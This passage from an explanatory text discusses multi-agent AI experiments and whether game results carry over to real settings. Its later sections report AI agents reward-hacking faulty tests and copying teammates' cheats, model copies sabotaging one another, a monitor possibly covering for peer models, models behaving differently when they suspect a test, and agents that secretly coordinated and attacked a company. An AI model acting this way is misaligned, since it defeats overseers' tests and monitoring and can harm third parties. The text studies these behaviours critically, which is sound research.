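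| Player | Seconds per decision | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.6 | −40 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 46 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1.6 | 31.5 |
| o3-mini | 5.1 | −20.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 6.7 | −42.5 |
| Simple program without a language model | 0 | 65 |

While o3-mini chose its next task, the game advanced about 20 steps. The small Llama model answered quickly but chose badly, and none of the language models did as well as the simple program. These models are now outdated, but results from running games show that slow responses are still a problem for newer ones.

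The researchers then combined the two approaches in DPT-Agent. A fast controller, based on the simple program, always has a next task ready and plans how to do it. It keeps working while a language model analyzes the game so far, infers the partner's habits and writes guidelines for working together, even if this takes ten seconds. The model also turns its conclusions into short pieces of code that change the controller's priorities, for example to cook more beef when fewer than three pieces are ready.

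DPT-Agent helped slow models most. When paired with simple artificial partners, o3-mini at its highest reasoning effort scored 55 with DPT-Agent, compared with −43 with ReAct, a standard method in which a model reasons before each action.

For the test with people, the researchers used the faster GPT-4o mini and gave the comparison agents a fast controller too. Each participant played with all four agents in one of two kitchens. The table gives the average team scores for the 68 students who remained after exclusions. Reflexion, another standard method, has a model review its failures.

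| Agent | Kitchen 1 (36 people) | Kitchen 2 (32 people) |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 99.0 | 115.0 |
| Reflexion | 97.8 | 119.7 |
| DPT-Agent without inference about the partner | 103.2 | 152.0 |
| Full DPT-Agent | 111.5 | 160.6 |

DPT-Agent's advantage is convincing in the second kitchen. In the first, its lead of about 12 points over ReAct is small compared with the uncertainty in the averages (standard errors of 5.4 and 9.9). Inferring the partner's habits added about 8 points in each kitchen, too little for this experiment to show that it helped. Participants in the second kitchen ranked the version without this inference slightly higher, possibly because it did more of the work.

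More recent systems do more of the slow reasoning before play begins. Chirra and colleagues had models write programs for Overcooked in advance, which avoids delays during play. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses a language model to build decision trees that predict the partner's behaviour and choose the agent's action. Pan and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol study Jev's failures between attempts and write instructions for it. Two rounds of coaching raised Jev's average score in running games from 13.5 to 24.2, with no calls to the slower model during play.

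*CoWork-X* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to cooperation. Two agents played the burger game with the same program, and a language model revised the program after each game. For example, the model found that both agents sometimes planned to use the last piece of bread, so it changed the program to treat bread as available only if there were at least two pieces. The score rose from 160 to 180.

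Over 30 games, CoWork-X averaged 96.3 points, compared with 6.2 for DPT-Agent using the same language model. It needed 2.6 seconds of computing per game during play, while DPT-Agent needed 71. But CoWork-X could improve from one game to the next, while DPT-Agent started afresh each time, so speed doesn't explain the whole difference. CoWork-X was unreliable, scoring 180 in seven of its last ten games but −50 in two others. Both its players always ran the same program, as in self-play, so its rules may depend on a partner that behaves the same way. Lin and colleagues have not tested it with people.

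## Whether results from games carry over to the world

Most of the experiments described so far matter mainly for what they imply about settings outside the game, such as a road, a fishing ground or a company that runs hundreds of software agents. Whether a result holds in those settings depends partly on which part of the result someone wants to use.

| What might transfer | Example | What has to be alike |
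|---|---|---|
| A number | A committed quarter of a group can overturn a convention | Nearly everything, including payoffs, memory and group size |
| The direction of an effect | People clean more when others can see who cleans | Enough that no other difference reverses the effect |
| A mechanism | Drivers who approach faster have less time to exchange messages | The steps that link cause and effect |
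| A trained agent | An agent that cooks well with strangers | What the agent observes, what it can do and whom it meets |

Numerical results transfer least well. For example, the critical mass needed to overturn a convention differed greatly between groups of people and groups of language models. A mechanism can carry over even if its overall effect doesn't, because something in the new setting may outweigh it. Drivers might approach a real crossing faster if their cars could swerve by themselves, but this would hardly affect who goes first at crossings with traffic lights. An agent trained to serve onion soup in a grid game can't do the same job in a restaurant, so researchers mostly hope that the training method will transfer.

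### The argument for transfer

Most claims about the wider world concern the direction of an effect. The case for believing that it will be the same outside the game has four premises:

1. The game keeps the incentives that matter in the target setting.
2. Players respond to those incentives and not to being in a game.
3. The players resemble the people or agents in the target setting.
4. Differences in stakes, speed and duration don't reverse the effect.

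If one of these were false, the conclusion could still be true, for instance because two differences cancelled out, but the experiment would give little reason to believe it.

### Checking games against the field

Researchers can test whether game results carry over by measuring the same people in a game and in the setting it represents. Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld (2010), in *Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management*, did this with 49 groups of forest users in Ethiopia. They used an experiment to measure how many members of each group were conditional cooperators, people who contribute more when others do. Groups with more conditional cooperators managed their forests more successfully. Conditional cooperators also enforced cooperation by spending their own time monitoring the forest.

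Behaviour in a short experiment thus predicted the state of a forest, which takes years to change. But experience of managing the forest might partly explain the behaviour in the experiment. People whose neighbours have looked after a forest for years have learned that cooperation benefits them, and may expect the same in the game.

Rustagi's later study of Ethiopian forests, *The Interdependence of Formal Rules and Civic Capital*, found effects among young broadleaf trees, which cattle eat, but not among conifers, which cattle avoid. This comparison helps rule out better soil or more rain as the cause, since either would probably have helped the conifers too. Rustagi concludes that successful cooperation needs both formal rules and civic-minded users who enforce them. A game that measures only people's willingness to cooperate would leave out the role of formal rules.

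The evidence for individuals is much weaker. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2019), in *On the External Validity of Social Preference Games*, compared people's behaviour in several games with their behaviour in several field situations and their own reports of past behaviour. Behaviour in the games explained both poorly. In the earlier studies they reviewed, the average correlation between laboratory and field behaviour was 0.14, which means that behaviour in the game accounts for about 2% of the variation in behaviour outside it. Only about 40% of the correlations were statistically significant.

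Some of this weakness comes from measurement error, since a single choice is a noisy sign of what someone is like. The standard formula is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability in the game × reliability in the field).

If both measures had a reliability of 0.5, an observed correlation of 0.14 would imply a true correlation of 0.28. That would still account for only 8% of the variation, so measurement noise is unlikely to be the only reason the observed correlation is weak.

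The two sets of findings are compatible. Rustagi and colleagues compared groups, and averaging over members evens out much of the chance variation in how each person plays. Conditional cooperation also closely resembles the problem forest users face, whereas sharing money with a stranger may have little in common with helping a colleague. Games therefore look more useful for predicting which groups will manage a shared resource well than which individuals will be generous.

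Neither study tests the most common use of these games, finding out whether a change such as a fine or a new way to communicate alters behaviour. A fine could reduce free-riding both in the laboratory and at a lake even if the most generous people in one place were not the most generous in the other. Weak correlations between individuals' behaviour in the two settings are therefore a reason for caution about this use, but they don't invalidate it.

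### When the game has the wrong incentives

Social dilemmas are a poor model of situations in which people can help others at no loss to themselves. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) point out that many coordination problems at work are of this kind, such as sharing documentation or unblocking a teammate. They built a game in which players lost nothing by helping, and told eight language models to maximise the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%.

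Agents may fail to help each other at work even when they have no selfish reason to withhold help. Someone who mistook this for free-riding might test fines in a public goods game. Even if the fines increased cooperation in the game, they might not lead the original agents to help each other.

Small rules can also determine which game people or machines are playing. Anagnou and Salge cite an economic analysis that models the speed race among high-frequency trading firms, described earlier, as a prisoner's dilemma and traces it to exchanges processing orders continuously. If exchanges instead processed orders in frequent batches, the race would disappear. A laboratory market with realistic profits but the wrong timing rule could therefore mislead researchers about how firms behave.

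### What language models bring to a game

People know when they are taking part in an experiment, but few have read the research behind it. A language model may have been trained on that research, as Barrie and Törnberg argued about the naming game. A model that recognises a prisoner's dilemma could cooperate because its training text praises cooperation, or defect because textbooks identify defection as the equilibrium. Neither result would show how the model behaves when the same payoffs arise unannounced during a purchasing task.

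Researchers can rename the moves or hide the payoff rule, as some experiments described earlier did. This makes the game harder to recognize, but a model may still identify it from its structure. Researchers would do better to embed the dilemma in ordinary work and check whether the result changes.

A model might also suspect that it is being tested without recognising the game. It could then behave better than usual, or focus on pleasing whoever is scoring it. To detect this, researchers could run the same task with more and less obvious signs of a test. If the model behaved differently, the version with less obvious signs would probably be the better guide to ordinary use. Similar behaviour in both would be reassuring only if that version was convincing as ordinary use.

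Payoffs are another difficulty. A person in a public goods game keeps the money they earn, while an agent is usually only told to maximise its points. Anagnou and Salge object that experimenters who give language models such goals can't find out what the models act as if they care about when no goal is given.

Similar doubts arise about experiments in which agents seem to protect each other. Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) describes research led by the computer scientist Dawn Song, who warns that an AI monitor might not report another model's failures because it is protecting a peer. Some critics told Axios that the results may reflect how the experiment was structured more than spontaneous cooperation. Researchers could settle this by varying the structure and checking whether the agents still protect each other.

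### Choosing players like those outside

Researchers who study people can recruit players from the setting they want to learn about. *Evaluating the Role of Social Capital* uses a resource game played in 2021 by frankincense harvesters from 11 areas of western Ethiopia. The harvesters belonged to cooperatives that manage the forest there, and they played 18 rounds in groups of five. The game's time scale is still unrealistic, because a round passes far more quickly than a harvesting season.

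Replacing people with language models changes much more. Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, present a method for recording what changes when researchers rerun a human group study with agents. They compare the two studies at four levels:

- **The individual:** a person's knowledge and life experience become a language model and its training data.
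- **The participant:** someone with a memory and an identity becomes an agent with a written persona and limited memory.
- **The group:** free conversation becomes a set of rules about who speaks when.
- **The procedure:** instructions and payments in a laboratory become steps in a computer program.

Deck and colleagues tried the method on an experiment by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer, in which groups of five students chose a principle for distributing income before learning which income class they would be in. They could choose to maximise the lowest income, the average income, or the average with either a guaranteed minimum or a limit on inequality. The choice affected how much money they took home, and if they couldn't all agree, a random draw decided their pay. In the version with agents, the payoffs were symbolic and the agents spoke in turn.

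| Who deliberated | Groups | Chose the highest average with a guaranteed minimum | Reached no agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 23 | 7 |
| Agents, main version | 33 | 29 | 3 |
| Agents using US models | 33 | 21 | 6 |
| Agents using Chinese models | 33 | 15 | 4 |
| Agents with English personas | 34 | 30 | 4 |
| Agents with Mandarin personas | 34 | 27 | 6 |
| Agents with Spanish personas | 34 | 17 | 15 |

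The most popular principle was the same for people and agents in every version. In the main version, agents also seemed to agree more readily than people, but the evidence is borderline because there were so few groups. The comparison depends on language, so testing only English or only Spanish could have led to opposite conclusions. Agents with English personas ended without agreement less often than people did, while agents with Spanish personas did so about twice as often as people.

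The choice of model also affected the results. With Chinese models, 14 groups chose to maximise the lowest income, which only one human group had done. Deck and colleagues warn that researchers could adjust such settings until they get the result they want, a practice they call *translation hacking*.

One project reran 156 psychology and management experiments with language models. It reproduced 73 to 81% of the main effects but only 46 to 63% of the interactions, in which one factor changes the influence of another. This is a serious limitation for research on transfer, because an effect that changes with the setting is an interaction. Experiments with agents may therefore be more useful for suggesting that fines work than for finding where they would stop working.

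### Cheating among coding agents

Some recent experiments give agents real work instead of a game. In one, Anthropic asked 45 agents to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects, gave them a shared forum and had them review one another's findings. In another Anthropic test, three copies of a model each had to convert the same program to a different language. Nobody had told them that their instructions conflicted, and none knew at first about the others. The copies soon treated one another as deliberate obstructors and began to sabotage one another's work.

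Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how cheating spreads between agents that write code. Each agent had a programming problem, tools for editing and testing its code, and a rule against writing code merely to satisfy the tests. One test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. An agent could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or cheat by writing code to pass the faulty test. Agents in teams could open a record of their teammates' submissions, which were usually marked as accepted or rejected.

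Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents (counting each agent once per round). When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams, 94% of agents that saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The largest experiment used networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This gap may overstate the influence of neighbours, because the experiment didn't assign cheating neighbours at random once cheating had begun to spread. The gap also depended on the task. About a third of the agents worked on a second problem, and all 3,055 of them followed the rule.

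The experiments that changed one detail at a time provide better evidence about causes. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance of a cheat, the share of agents that copied it fell from 96% to 68%. Approval mattered, but most agents copied the cheat without it, perhaps because the cheat showed them code that passed. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated too.

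Vaid suggests that acceptance created a group norm. Under the definition with three tests, it probably wouldn't count as one, because the agents had no way to reward or punish each other. A player in the naming game gains by matching a partner, but an agent here gained only a working method by matching a teammate. If the problem is the shared method rather than a norm, marking a cheat as rejected won't be enough to prevent more cheating, and the system may have to remove the cheat from the record.

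Warnings also worked much better before a cheat had been accepted. After the same warning from an honest teammate, 20% of agents cheated when the record didn't say whether a cheat had been accepted, compared with 82% when it said one had.

These experiments satisfy some of the premises well. The players were the kinds of agents that companies use, they had realistic tools, and nobody told them to maximise points. The incentives are less typical, because no agent could pass its tests honestly and the researcher planted the first cheat in most experiments. Fourteen of the 17 experiments also used a single OpenAI model.

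Other models behaved differently. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so a ranking of models from one setting may not hold in another.

A company therefore can't use these percentages to estimate how often its own agents will cheat. The more general finding, that a model can behave well alone but badly when it can see others' work, is more likely to carry over. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson similarly argues from real incidents that safety properties of individual agents often don't extend to groups.

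### Agents that gave up their own task

One of those incidents began in July 2026, when OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a hacking benchmark. Each was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to leave each other messages, and roughly 700 later attacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes agents that risked failing their own task, or ended their run early, to get information for the others.

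Such information is a public good, since one agent does the work of obtaining it and everyone can use it. A selfish agent would leave the work to others, but METR didn't notice any agents doing this. This is weaker evidence of cooperation than it seems, given what the agents thought they were giving up.

Suppose an agent values only its own success and has a 60% chance of passing if it continues. It would give up that chance by ending its run. If it instead thinks its chance is close to zero, it would give up almost nothing, so even a slight tendency to help would make it volunteer.

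Many agents thought they were in the second position. They had already seen an answer obtained in a forbidden way and expected a check of their records to disqualify them. One agent with a very large remaining budget hesitated, then agreed after others pressured it, reasoning that its own utility was "maybe already near zero". The agent that had proposed one type of experiment, however, withdrew from it because it judged the likely benefit too small to justify the risk to its own task.

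The agents were also wrong about the check, which OpenAI didn't run. An observer who calculated the payoffs from the actual scoring rules would therefore have overestimated how willing the agents were to sacrifice themselves. The same problem can arise in a laboratory, because researchers don't always know what payoffs players believe they face.

Why the agents helped is less clear. In i24NEWS's *AI Agents Are Learning To Work Together* (2026), the sociologist Or Rubin offers three possible explanations: models learn to be agreeable and so give in to pressure, they absorb examples of self-sacrifice from human writing, or their training rewards success as a group. Whether the behaviour transfers may depend on which explanation is right. If group rewards are the cause, agents trained without them may not help. If agreeableness is the cause, agents should help less often when nobody is pressuring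 them. One researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, but METR didn't investigate whether that training caused the behaviour.

The incident had no control group, and METR relied heavily on AI agents to search about 1,300 very long transcripts. METR warns that these search agents were often unreliable and may have exaggerated how well the agents in the incident coordinated. Conditions also differed from an ordinary workplace, because the agents knew that they were being scored and many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. METR's automated analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest time found that 97 were interested in the scoring program, while 21 expressed a wish to help their peers or the group. The incident shows that agents can cooperate on a large scale without an experimenter designing a game for it, but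 it doesn't show how often they would do so in everyday work.

### Right of way for automated cars

Differences in speed and duration between a game and the world can reverse a result. A slow model may win only if the game pauses while it decides, and a committed minority may need a long game to win. The four premises are therefore worth applying to a case in which decisions are fast and mistakes can kill.

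The robot-car experiment found that drivers took turns less when their cars could swerve by themselves. Someone might conclude from this that automated cars will also stop taking turns when two of them meet on a narrow street.

**The incentives** are different because a real crash is so costly. In the earlier example with automatic steering, a driver facing someone who went straight earned 8 points by also going straight and 7 by swerving. This assumed that the steering always prevented a crash. If it fails in a share *p* of encounters, and a crash costs *K* points more than a successful swerve, going straight earns

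8 − *pK*.

With *K* at 20,000, a failure rate of one in 20,000 cancels the advantage of going straight. At any higher rate, giving way is the better reply to a driver who goes straight, so the game becomes Chicken again, as it was in manual cars. In the experiment, drivers who crashed lost only a small bonus, so even a fairly high failure rate would not have turned the game back into Chicken.

People could also have driven differently because they were in a game. They were in no physical danger, and some may have held their course out of curiosity or for fun, which they would be unlikely to do with passengers on board.

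**The players** would be software that follows its developers' priorities, rather than people with a steering aid. The experiment's pairs met ten times and could return a favour, but two strangers on a street may never meet again. Two companies' fleets, though, might meet thousands of times a day, so the companies would be the real players in a repeated game. Each could gain by making its cars slightly pushier, even if all passengers ended up waiting longer. The students who programmed trading agents faced a similar dilemma.

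Faster communication could instead make agreement easier on real roads than in the experiment, where drivers often passed each other before a message arrived. Two automated cars could exchange messages in a fraction of a second, so they could agree who goes first even when approaching fast. The problem would remain if one driver were human and had to notice and understand a signal.

The experiment therefore gives little reason to expect less turn-taking between two fully automated cars. It is more relevant to people who use steering aids and choose their own speed, because they resemble its participants and may lack time to communicate for the same reason. Even for them, the more serious consequences of a real crash could reverse the effect.

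Data from real roads would be a much better basis for a prediction. The robot-car experiment included no driving in traffic, and *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* cites a review of 76 studies of people working with autonomous machines, most of them done in laboratories. Yasseri and colleagues note that experiments can identify causes, while field studies and digital records show how people behave in natural settings. A company could provide some of both kinds of evidence by updating randomly chosen cars to give way earlier or later. Researchers could then record who gives way on the same streets, how long each driver waits and how often both stop. They should also record whether the other driver could tell that the car was automated, to separate any machine penalty from a response to the car's behaviour.
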